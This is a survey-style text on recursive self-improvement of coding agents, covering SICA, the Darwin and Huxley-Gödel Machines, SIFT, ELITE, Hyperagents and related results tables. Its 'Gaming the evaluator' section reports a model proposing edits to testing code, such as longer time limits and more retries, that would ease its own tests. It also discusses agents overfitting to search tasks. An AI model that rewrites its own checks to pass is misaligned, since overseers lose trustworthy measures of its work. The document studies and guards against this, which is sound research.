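An agent that can neither prove a successor better nor trust its own estimate of the successor's utility can still test the successor by running it. A test needs no axioms and can reveal effects that nobody predicted. But it shows only how the successor performs on the cases tested. It also measures how well the successor does its current job, which may differ from how well it will produce its own successors.

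### Scoring programs by their distance from the best one

Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, studied the ability to produce good successors in a very simple model. The model ignores everything about a program except the probabilities with which it generates each program in a finite set. The current program generates a candidate, and the candidate replaces it if it has a better score. A program's score is the expected number of steps from that program to the best one, so lower is better. Wang's example has four programs:

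| Current program | Generates p₁ | Generates p₂ | Generates p₃ | Generates p₄ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ (the best) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| p₂ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 4/3 |
| p₃ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8/3 |
| p₄ | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | about 3.06 |

The definition looks circular, because the scores determine which candidates the system accepts, and this determines how many steps it needs. Wang avoids the circle by scoring the programs from best to worst:

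1. The best program, p₁, gets a score of 0.
2. At first the system accepts only p₁. From p₂ it needs 1/0.75 = 4/3 steps on average, from p₃ it needs 4, and from p₄ it never arrives. The lowest of these belongs to p₂, which gets a score of 4/3.
3. The system now accepts p₂ as well. From p₃, the expected number of steps $E$ satisfies $E = 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac43 + \tfrac12 E$, so $E = 8/3$. From p₄, it satisfies $E = 1 + 0.58 \cdot \tfrac43 + 0.42E$, so $E$ is about 3.06. The lower value gives p₃ its score of 8/3.
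4. Since p₄ never generates p₃, its own value stays at 3.06.

Although p₄ never generates the best program, its score is close to that of p₃ because it often generates p₂. An evaluator that gave credit only for generating the best program directly would give p₄ no credit for this. A wrong ranking can also stop the search. If the evaluator ranked p₄ above p₂, a system running p₄ would reject the only other program it can generate. p₄ would then be an end program, which the system keeps forever, even though it is not the best one.

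Wang also simulated random sets of up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) programs. The search started from a program that generated every program with equal probability. Each of the others could generate between 10 and 100 programs chosen at random. The expected number of steps grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling added about the same number of steps.

However, as Wang points out, computing the scores takes longer than trying every program. The calculation follows every link from one program to another, and $2^{20}$ programs with an average of 55 links each have about 58 million links, compared with about a million programs to try. The random links probably also make the search look more effective than it would be with real programs. They let each program generate dozens of others from anywhere in the set, so short chains connect almost any two.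 A real program is more likely to generate programs similar to itself.

To get a score with less computation, Wang suggests giving each program a design task with a measurable result. Recent coding agents work in much the same way, but their scores are noisy and sometimes biased. Wang leaves open how a search behaves with such scores.

The success-story algorithm, an older method, needs no separate test. Jürgen Schmidhuber and his collaborators developed it in the 1990s for agents that modify themselves while they work. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) says that at each checkpoint the algorithm undoes the changes that did not lead to a higher long-term rate of reward. Suppose an agent earns 100 units in its first 100 hours. It makes change A and earns 150 in the next 100 hours, then makes change B and earns 120 in the 100 hours after that. The agent has earned 1.2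 units an hour since B, less than the 1.35 it has earned since A, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A because 1.35 is more than the agent's lifetime average of 1.23.

Rewards can also rise because the environment got easier, and the algorithm would then attribute the increase to the latest change. Researchers who test coding agents avoid this by resetting the test environment before every trial.

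### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

A coding agent consists of a language model and the code that gives it instructions and tools, such as a file editor. Since the agent's job is to edit code, it can edit its own. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built one called SICA, which changes this code but leaves the model's weights alone. Each iteration has four steps:

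1. Run the newest agent on a set of benchmarks and store the results in the archive.
2. Choose the agent with the highest utility so far.
3. Have that agent study the archive, pick an improvement and write it into the code.
4. Treat the result as the newest agent and start again.

If $s$ is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, $c$ the cost of a problem in dollars and $t$ the time in seconds, the utility is

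$$U = 0.5\,s + 0.25\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\big)\Big) + 0.25\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\big)\Big)$$

SICA halves this if the agent runs out of time. The formula gives surprisingly little weight to solving problems. An agent that immediately gave up on every problem, at no cost, would get 0.5. The first agent got only about 0.59, based on the averages that Robeyns and colleagues report, if the four benchmarks count equally. This evaluator would have done little to stop the search from drifting towards agents that give up, though that did not happen.

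Robeyns and colleagues used four benchmarks. The hardest for the first agent was SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from software projects. They used a random 50 of its 500 tasks. The other three benchmarks tested file editing, finding where a symbol is defined, and competition-style programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Iteration | SWE-bench Verified | File editing | Finding symbols | LiveCodeBench | Cost per problem |
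|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 82% | 35% | 65% | $1.91 |
| 4 | 38% | 88% | 31% | 54% | $2.70 |
| 9 | 47% | 88% | 40% | 61% | $2.03 |
| 13 | 27% | 86% | 40% | 61% | $1.66 |
| 14 | 53% | 94% | 34% | 67% | $2.20 |
| 15 | 51% | 91% | 40% | 71% | $1.70 |

The first agent could change a file only by overwriting it, but it soon wrote itself better editing tools. At iteration 9 it added a tool that finds symbols by parsing the code. Robeyns and colleagues suggest that this tool may have benefited from most of the test code being in Python.

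The drop at iteration 13 did no lasting damage, because SICA returns to the best agent in the archive. But choosing the highest score favours lucky agents. On 50 tasks, chance moves a score near 50% by about 7 points in either direction, so the highest-scoring of sixteen agents is probably somewhat worse than its score suggests.

SICA improved little on hard math and science questions. The starting agent averaged 76% on two benchmarks of such questions, while o3-mini, the reasoning model it could call, scored 87% and 79% on its own. The agent often just passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning steps the agent later added to its code interrupted the model's reasoning. Changes to the code seem to help most on long tasks where the model needs good tools.

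### The Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA always builds on its best agent, so it can get stuck at a local optimum. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and three co-authors introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025 to search more widely. It starts from an agent with two tools, one for editing files and one for running commands, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
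2. Give the parent its own code and records of tasks it failed, and have it change the code to fix a weakness.
3. Test the child on a few tasks, and go on to a larger set only if the results are promising.
4. Store the child and its score in the archive, where it can become a parent in turn.

A mediocre agent can therefore still produce new agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's version for Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 programming tasks in six languages, the early test has 10 tasks and the later one 50. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, report that the machine raised its score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7% in a search of 80 agents. They put the cost of such a search on SWE-bench at more than $22,000.

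It is less clear how much the wider search contributes. Wang and colleagues ran SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine from the same starting agent, with the same models and a limit of 800 tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SICA reached 50.0%, a difference of two tasks. SICA also ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 27.1% and SICA scored 25.4%.

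### Scoring a lineage

Both systems rely on the assumption that an agent with a good score will have good descendants. Wang and colleagues dispute this, and their Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses each parent by the results of its whole lineage. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants.

Let $C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)$ be the clade of agent $a$ in the archive $\mathcal{T}_B$ that exists when the budget runs out. The clade metaproductivity of $a$ is

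$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T},a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[U\Big(\operatorname*{argmax}_{a'\in C(\mathcal{T}_B,a)} \mathrm{Score}_\pi(a')\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the present archive, $\pi$ is the rule that runs the search, $\mathrm{Score}_\pi$ is how that rule picks its final agent, and $U$ is the share of tasks an agent solves. The quantity is the expected performance of the agent picked from this clade at the end of the search. Like Wang's 2018 scores, it measures a program by what the program leads to.

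Nobody can calculate this expectation in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests already done:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by all agents in the clade}}{\text{tests taken by all agents in the clade}}$$

Suppose agent A has passed 6 of 10 tests and each of its two children has passed 3 of 10. Agent B has passed only 4 of 10, but each of its two children has passed 5. SICA would choose A, which has the best individual score. The new estimate ranks B above A, because B's clade has passed 14 of 30 tests, or 47%, while A's has passed 12 of 30, or 40%. B's children rank highest, at 50% each, since they have no descendants yet and their estimates are just their own scores.

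For every agent, the machine draws a random number from a distribution centred near the agent's estimate, then chooses the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide for a clade with few tests, so an uncertain candidate can be chosen even if its estimate isn't the highest. The distributions narrow as the budget runs out.

SICA tests every new agent on the whole set, so with 60 tasks, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides separately when to test an agent and when to create one. It runs one test at a time, mostly on agents that have done well, and creates a new agent when the number of tests raised to the power 0.6 is at least the number of agents. This rule allows about 55 agents for 800 tests. Giving more tests to good agents also weights the estimate towards the best members of a clade, which is closer to the definition than a plain average would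 be.

### The theorem about the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who could look up true clade metaproductivity could use it to run a Gödel machine, the design that rewrites itself only after a proof. The theorem assumes that:

- only the performance of the final agent matters, and nothing before it earns a reward;
- tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task never changes;
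- the machine knows its utility function, and searching for proofs costs nothing;
- every self-modification uses one unit of a known budget.

In this setting the machine chooses between a parent and its child, then produces a new child from the one it keeps. It can never return to a rejected agent, so every agent it can reach after keeping $a$ belongs to the clade of $a$. The expected performance of the final agent is therefore exactly the clade metaproductivity of $a$. Comparing this value for the parent and the child shows which one to keep.

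The assumptions remove most of the original problem's difficulty, which came from the machine having a single life and losing time to searching for proofs. The theorem also applies to the true values and does not limit how much an agent can lose by using the estimate. It explains why it makes sense to measure lineage, but evidence for the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to come from experiments.

### Does the lineage predict better?

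To check the estimates, Wang and colleagues took the finished search trees and compared each method's score for an agent with the best result among that agent's descendants. They left out of the lineage estimate the branch that contained this best result, since including it would have given away the answer. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none:

| Score used | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
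|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: the agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: the agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine: the clade's score | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose estimates rest on more tests. The lineage estimate does better in every column, though its unweighted lead on SWE-bench Verified is small. It has an advantage because it uses the results of other descendants, while the older scores use only the agent's own. Each method's figures come from its own tree, so the methods are also compared on different agents.

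The searches themselves gave these results, each after up to 800 tests:

| | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The large savings in time come partly from running tests and self-modifications in parallel. The gain in accuracy over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified is again only two tasks.

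A longer search, using all 500 tasks and 8,000 tests, raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than that of any human-designed agent on the public leaderboard that used the same model, GPT-5 mini. Wang and colleagues then tested this agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, 207 of which had not been used in the search. It solved 40.1% of those 207, up from 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a leading human design, solved 39.6% with the same model, only one task fewer, so the title's "human-level" is a fair description.

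### Replacing tests with a judge

Testing accounts for most of the cost of these searches, so Fu and colleagues' system, SIFT, adds a language model that compares agents by their code. The model receives the source files of a new agent and an existing one, but not the benchmark tasks, and predicts which agent is better. SIFT compares each new agent with up to ten existing agents this way, at about 4 cents per comparison, while a test on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6.

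Since a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, SIFT combines its verdicts with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their games. Each agent $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$, and the model assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}$$

An agent with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts and then draws a parent with probability

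$$P(i) \propto \exp\big(-\alpha\,r_b(i) - \beta\,r_a(i) - \eta\log(1+v_i)\big)$$

where $r_b$ is the agent's rank by strength, $r_a$ its rank by test results and $v_i$ the number of times it has already been a parent. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ set the weight of each term. If $\eta$ is 1, an agent that has been a parent three times has a quarter of the chance it would otherwise have. The search can continue from an agent the judge likes while its tests are still running.

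With o3-mini as the coding model, SIFT raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 35.1%. Three repeat searches ended between 32.0% and 35.6%, all above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%. Without the judge, SIFT reached 29.8%, so the judge seems to account for most of the advantage. With a different coding model, SIFT reached 31.1%, only slightly more than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 30.5%, but it used 224 CPU-hours instead of 347.

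The judge was most useful for picking the final agent. Fu and colleagues used Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 long command-line tasks. They tested agents on 50 of the tasks during the search, then ran the chosen agents three times on all 89. The agent with the highest score during the search averaged 28.1%, slightly less than the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent the judge preferred averaged 36.7%. The judge had found two problems in the top scorer's code: a risky rewrite of a tool and a new verification step that was switched off by default.

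These are single searches, and the judge in the strongest ones was a more capable model than the one doing the coding. Part of the improvement therefore came from the stronger model's judgments rather than from self-improvement. The judge also needs enough context. Its ranking correlated with Polyglot results at 0.68 when it read complete files, but only at 0.40 when it read just the changes.

### Gaming the evaluator

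An agent can raise its score by getting better at the tasks or by making the test easier. In Fu and colleagues' Polyglot searches, the model that diagnosed failures occasionally proposed changes to the testing code that would have made the test easier, such as longer time limits or more retries. SIFT restricts which files an agent may write to and rejects any change to the testing code, so none of these proposals got into the final experiments.

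This is the practical reason for keeping the evaluator in the ultimate program, where no candidate can edit it. The model may not have intended to cheat. A timeout looks the same in a log whether the agent was too slow or the limit was too short, so a model told to fix failures may try to fix either one.

An agent can fit the particular tasks it is tested on even when the files are protected. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks. Scores on those tasks rose by 26.7 and 28.3 points, respectively. On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, which were not used in the search, the resulting agents' scores differed from the starting agent's by less than 1.5 points.

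Other results are more encouraging. The agent that Wang and colleagues moved to SWE-bench Lite kept a gain of 5.3 points on unseen tasks, although these were much like the ones in its search. In a second experiment by Ren and colleagues, with a different language model, the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 6 to 8 points on the other benchmarks. How well improvements transfer seems to depend on the model and on how similar the new tasks are. Either way, a score on the tasks that guided a search is a poor measure of the improvement.

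### Searching without benchmark scores

Ren and colleagues went further and removed benchmark tasks from the search altogether. Their system, ELITE, produces each new generation in four steps:

1. The current agent's code goes to a language model, which proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation.
2. The model implements each proposal separately, starting from the same parent, to make seven children.
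3. Fixed scripts discard children that do not compile, do not load or change files they should leave alone.
4. The model reads the remaining children, decides which of their changes fit together, and rewrites those as one new agent. This agent replaces the parent if it passes stricter checks that it runs and can use its tools.

In one case, one child had learned to read a command's complete output, and another had learned to report whether the command had failed. The combined agent could do both. A search that keeps only the best child would have lost one of these abilities, at least for that generation.

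| After a search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

The first column favors the two machines that use tests, because they searched on the same 60 tasks used for scoring. ELITE came close to them on those tasks without having seen them, and it did better on the other two benchmarks. When Ren and colleagues changed ELITE to keep the child with the best test result instead of combining children, its score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7%, but its scores on the others fell to 70.0% and 62.0%. They ran that variant only once, but this is the pattern one would expect if selecting agents by test results fits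 them to the test.

ELITE still depends on the simple checks. Without them, its average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. The checks reject broken programs but don't detect when a working program has become worse. In one search that Ren and colleagues analysed afterwards, performance fell after two of the five accepted changes. The first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the rest of the search added only 5 points. Most of the gain came from one round of competent programming, and little came from agents improving their own successors.

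The agent in *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) tries to learn from how earlier versions edited themselves. It reads records of those edits, including the commands that failed, and then edits its own code. The new version replaces the old one if it runs. Two lineages work in parallel and can read each other's records. One is instructed to add abilities, and the other to get better at changing its approach when something goes wrong.

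Tools built during the search for a successor can also help with other work. One agent had trouble reading long records, so it built a text search tool that limits its output. Later versions used that tool on real programming tasks, for example to find the code that called a function they had just repaired. Another tool, built for reading the records, was never useful outside the search for a successor.

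After ten generations, Yang and colleagues tested both final agents on three benchmarks, with two families of models:

| | Starting agent | Abilities lineage | Adapting lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6 | 53.3% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, DeepSeek-V4 | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
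| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 | 43.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |

Ten of the twelve results are better than the starting agent's, one is the same, and one is worse. The searches cost $6.52 and $4.03. Two comparison methods that tested each version on ten tasks cost between $7.53 and $12.35 and gave similar results.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the agent doing the editing improves. They had the starting agent make every edit, while the edited code still carried over from one generation to the next. On SWE-bench Verified, the average score of the two final agents fell from 76.2% to 74.6% with the GPT models and from 86.7% to 83.8% with DeepSeek. Removing the records lowered scores by about the same amount. The two final agents together attempted 240 tasks, so these differences amount to between four and seven tasks. We would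 expect differences in this direction if improvement were recursive, but one search per condition is not enough to establish that it is.

Both systems depend on outside judgment, because they rely on a language model that can already distinguish good software from bad. Yang and colleagues also refined their instructions over several pilot searches by reading what the agents did. The results show that this judgment can replace a benchmark for a few generations, but without tests, neither system could detect a slow decline.

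### Failures that agents can repair but do not detect

A program that passed its tests may still stop working when conditions change, and someone or something has to detect the failure before the next round of improvement can begin. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (November 2026), Cao, Deng and Kersting examined whether agents prepare for such failures. They had agents write programs that run without calling a language model at each step. The agents revised these programs over many rounds, and a new version was kept only if it did the task better. The agents were also told to include checks on whatever the program relies on, such as the effects of its actions.

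Cao and colleagues then froze the programs and changed their environments in ways that still left the tasks possible. They counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original performance. For comparison, they built a general monitor that learns the normal range of many recorded quantities from 20 ordinary runs and raises an alarm when a run falls outside them. These are the results for programs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

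| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 5% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 18% |
| Adding and removing servers | 25 | 64% | 0% |
| Daily reports from several apps | 28 | 89% | 61% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 0% |

When Cao and colleagues called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired most of the failures its checks had missed. It fixed 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in the report task. Two weaker models repaired few failures in the server task, so they had trouble repairing failures as well as detecting them.

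One Seaquest program illustrates the cause. The player's submarine has to rescue divers, and the program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. Cao and colleagues changed the game so that divers swim away. The submarine never reached a diver again and rescues fell to zero, but the check never failed because it never ran. A simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number would have caught this. That rule missed less than 10% of the failures in each of the two arcade games and the server task, and 25% in Craftax.

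The agents could write better checks. When Codex was told in one added paragraph that only a failed check would call it back, its new programs missed 6% of failures in Seaquest instead of 69%, and 0% instead of 95% in the report task. Programs from three open models given the same paragraph still missed at least 84% of failures.

Detecting a failure late loses much of the value that repair could save. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day runs in which the environment changed before the fourth day. Failing Seaquest programs delivered 35% of their normal value without repair, 46% when their own checks triggered repair, and 81% when the general monitor did. Perfect repair would have raised the 46% by only one point if it still had to wait for the programs' own checks. However, the general monitor also raised an alarm for 52% to 69% of the programs that were coping with a change in these games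 and the server task.

The exact rates are uncertain because there were few programs outside Seaquest, and five of the environmental changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures in the whole study. The reason for the gap is clearer. Acceptance depended only on the task score, so nothing rewarded an agent for writing a useful check. Cao and colleagues did not try a search that also selects programs for how well they detect failures. Such a search would need an evaluator that keeps introducing environmental changes the agents have not seen. Otherwise, agents could write checks for the known changes and miss the next one.

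## Programs that rewrite their own successor rule

Coding agents that learn to solve software tasks also get better at producing successors, because changing an agent is itself a coding task. In other kinds of work, the two skills are separate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent that learned to write better poems would not necessarily get better at editing its own source code. To improve at that too, it needs access to the procedure that produces its successors.

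Write $p_0$ for the first program, $p$ for the parent chosen in the current round and $h$ for the record so far. If the editing procedure is frozen, the first program makes every change:

$$p' = \mathrm{run}(p_0;\ p, h)$$

If the editing procedure is open to editing, each parent makes its own:

$$p' = \mathrm{run}(p;\ p, h)$$

The two arrangements start out the same, since the first parent is $p_0$. They diverge once an edit changes the editing code. Descendants inherit that change and edit better or worse because of it, while a frozen $p_0$ keeps the same editing ability.

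Neither formula covers how a successor is accepted. Most of the systems described below let a program edit how it proposes successors but don't let it change the evaluator.

### EURISKO and the Self-Taught Optimizer

In 1976, Douglas Lenat's program AM explored mathematics using heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. For example, one heuristic in *Heuretics* sets both arguments of a two-argument function to the same value, which turns multiplication into squaring. Other heuristics rated AM's discoveries for usefulness and interest. But AM could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up, and in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown think this was its ultimate limitation.

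Letting the program explore heuristics as one more field seemed a straightforward remedy at the time. Lenat's *EURISKO* describes the resulting program, which learns new heuristics as well as new concepts. For example, a rule for narrowing any idea that succeeds only occasionally can apply to a mathematical concept, to another rule or to itself. A companion paper, Lenat (1983), gives dozens of examples of discoveries in many fields.

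EURISKO's user also acted as its evaluator, which makes it hard to tell how much of its success was due to the program. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem within reach, but no generation of automated mathematicians followed. He notes that Lenat, unusually for the field, went back to explain and repair AM's problems.

Also in 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed evolving programs together with the programs that modify them. Language models later made such ideas much easier to try. The Self-Taught Optimizer (2024) takes a program that improves code and applies it to its own source, as Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, explain. The idea fits in two lines:

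```
better_solver  = improve(solver)
better_improve = improve(improve)
```

An improver is harder to evaluate than a solver. A test can score a solver directly, but an improver has to be judged by the programs it returns, so scoring it takes at least one full round of improvement.

The Gödel Agent (2025) extends this from a single improver to an agent's full code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that both systems keep changes that improve task performance. Automated Design of Agentic Systems, or ADAS (2025), also searches over agents but uses a separate, fixed procedure to design them. This makes it a natural comparison for a system that can modify that procedure.

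### Two agents in one program

*Hyperagents* removes a restriction in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system with the same lead author. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model follows a fixed prompt to study a failed task and describe one improvement, which the agent then carries out. The agent can rewrite its own tools but not that prompt.

A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a task agent, which does the assigned work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the first version minimal. Its task agent sends the task to a language model in one call and returns the reply. Its meta agent has a command line and a file editor, and is given the locations of the code and past results and the number of rounds remaining. It is instructed simply to modify any part of the code.

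The search around this program works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Every child that runs goes into the archive with its scores. A parent with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children is drawn with a probability proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\bar\alpha)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the three highest scores. Suppose the archive holds an agent that scores 0.7 and has three children, and two childless agents that score 0.6 and 0.5. Their weights are 0.18, 0.50 and 0.27. The best agent is the least likely parent, because the search has already tried it three times.

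### The comparison with a frozen meta agent

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two tasks at once. In the first, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the second, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns. During the search, the reward function had to train the robot to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new one that would train the robot to raise its body as high as possible.

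Each method ran five times for 100 rounds. The table gives the median test score, with a 95% interval in parentheses:

| | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Same, with the meta agent frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Same, without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
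| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The third row shows the version that replicates ADAS. Hyperagents beat this version and the one without an archive by statistically significant margins on both jobs. Their lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is not significant, but they didn't need a person to rewrite the fixed prompt for each new job.

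The gap between 0.710 and 0.0 overstates the difference in reviewing ability. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its replies were not in the format the scoring program required, and Zhang and colleagues say this does not mean the language model knew nothing about reviewing papers. One later agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent can get about half the papers right just by giving readable answers, even if it barely distinguishes good papers from bad. Fixing the format is an ordinary programming task, but the frozen meta agent usually failed to do it in 100 rounds.

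Robot reward design is a fairer comparison because the frozen version did make progress there. Hyperagents still did clearly better, and the two intervals do not overlap. They also found a better kind of solution, with reward functions that nearly always taught the robot to jump, while those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often taught it only to stand tall.

The new system did no better than the Darwin Gödel Machine on coding, where the older system has a natural advantage. Over 80 rounds, the new system's score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7%, but it also started from a higher score.

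### What the meta agents added

The changes to the meta agents were mostly ordinary engineering bookkeeping. Several hyperagents wrote code to record every generation's scores and report whether the recent average was rising. Others kept a file of notes that later generations read before making changes.

One set of notes concerns the balance between accepting and rejecting papers. Generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but accepted only a quarter of all papers. Generation 64 judged 61% correctly and accepted about half. By generation 66, accuracy had dropped to 52% and the agent was accepting 94%. According to the notes, this was due to an over-correction in the previous generation, and the proposed fix was to combine the strictness of generation 55 with the balance of generation 64. The next version had explicit grounds for rejection and a target of rejecting 55% to 65% of papers.

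Some conclusions in the notes are stronger than the scores support. With 100 papers, a result near 60% varies by about 5 points by chance, so generations 55 and 64 were effectively tied. The extreme acceptance rate was a real fault, though, and a hyperagent also wrote a check for it that warns when one answer dominates. After one such warning, a run's accuracy recovered from 49% to 63%.

### The transfer test

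Record-keeping should be useful for any job. To find out whether it is, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to problems from mathematics olympiads. They measured improvement@k, or imp@k. A frozen meta agent $M$ starts from a task agent $A$ and generates up to $k$ new task agents from $A$ and its descendants. If $A_k^*$ is the one with the best validation score and $U$ is accuracy on the test set, then

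$$\mathrm{imp@}k(M, A) = U(A_k^*) - U(A)$$

Freezing $M$ separates its skill at improving task agents from any further improvement in $M$. These are the median gains after 50 rounds:

| Carried over from the earlier runs | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

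The paper's best evidence is that the methods the meta agents had learned on other tasks worked on this one almost as well without the task agents that had developed alongside them. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test.

All the starting scores were zero or close to it. The untrained task agent scored this low because of its output format, so part of the 0.620 again comes from giving answers in a readable form. The transferred hyperagents were also selected. Zhang and colleagues chose the ones from each run whose descendants had improved most, giving less credit for gains many generations later. This is a sensible way to find a good meta agent, and it is similar to scoring an agent by its lineage, but it means the test shows only what the best hyperagents can do.

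Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the gains accumulate. They let the transferred hyperagents go on modifying themselves for 200 rounds of mathematics grading and compared them with hyperagents that started from scratch. The transferred hyperagents finished at 0.640 and the others at 0.610, a difference that is not statistically significant. Earlier experience helped the transferred hyperagents reach this level sooner, but there is little sign that it let them reach a higher one.

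The transfer test makes the case for compounding look even weaker. In that test, a frozen meta agent reached 0.630 in 50 rounds. Running four times as many rounds and letting the meta agent improve itself added only one point. Zhang and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by noting, correctly, that gains get harder as scores rise. They also report that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds, and suspect that the fixed tasks and scoring are the cause.

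The system did somewhat better when it started from a good human design. With an existing automatic grader as its task agent and a transferred meta agent, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader gave intermediate grades to more of the partly correct solutions, which the old one tended to mark either right or wrong, but it recognised slightly fewer fully correct solutions.

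The amount of computing per round also varies. An evolved agent may call the language model more often than its ancestor did, up to a time limit, and none of these comparisons holds total computing equal.

### Letting agents choose the parents

In the main experiments the rule for drawing parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues opened it to editing in a smaller study, where the newest agent in the archive chose the parents for the next round and could rewrite the method. The search began with random choice. The scores are averages over paper review and robot reward design:

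| How the search chooses parents | Median test score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| By a rule the agents can rewrite | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| By the fixed formula | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

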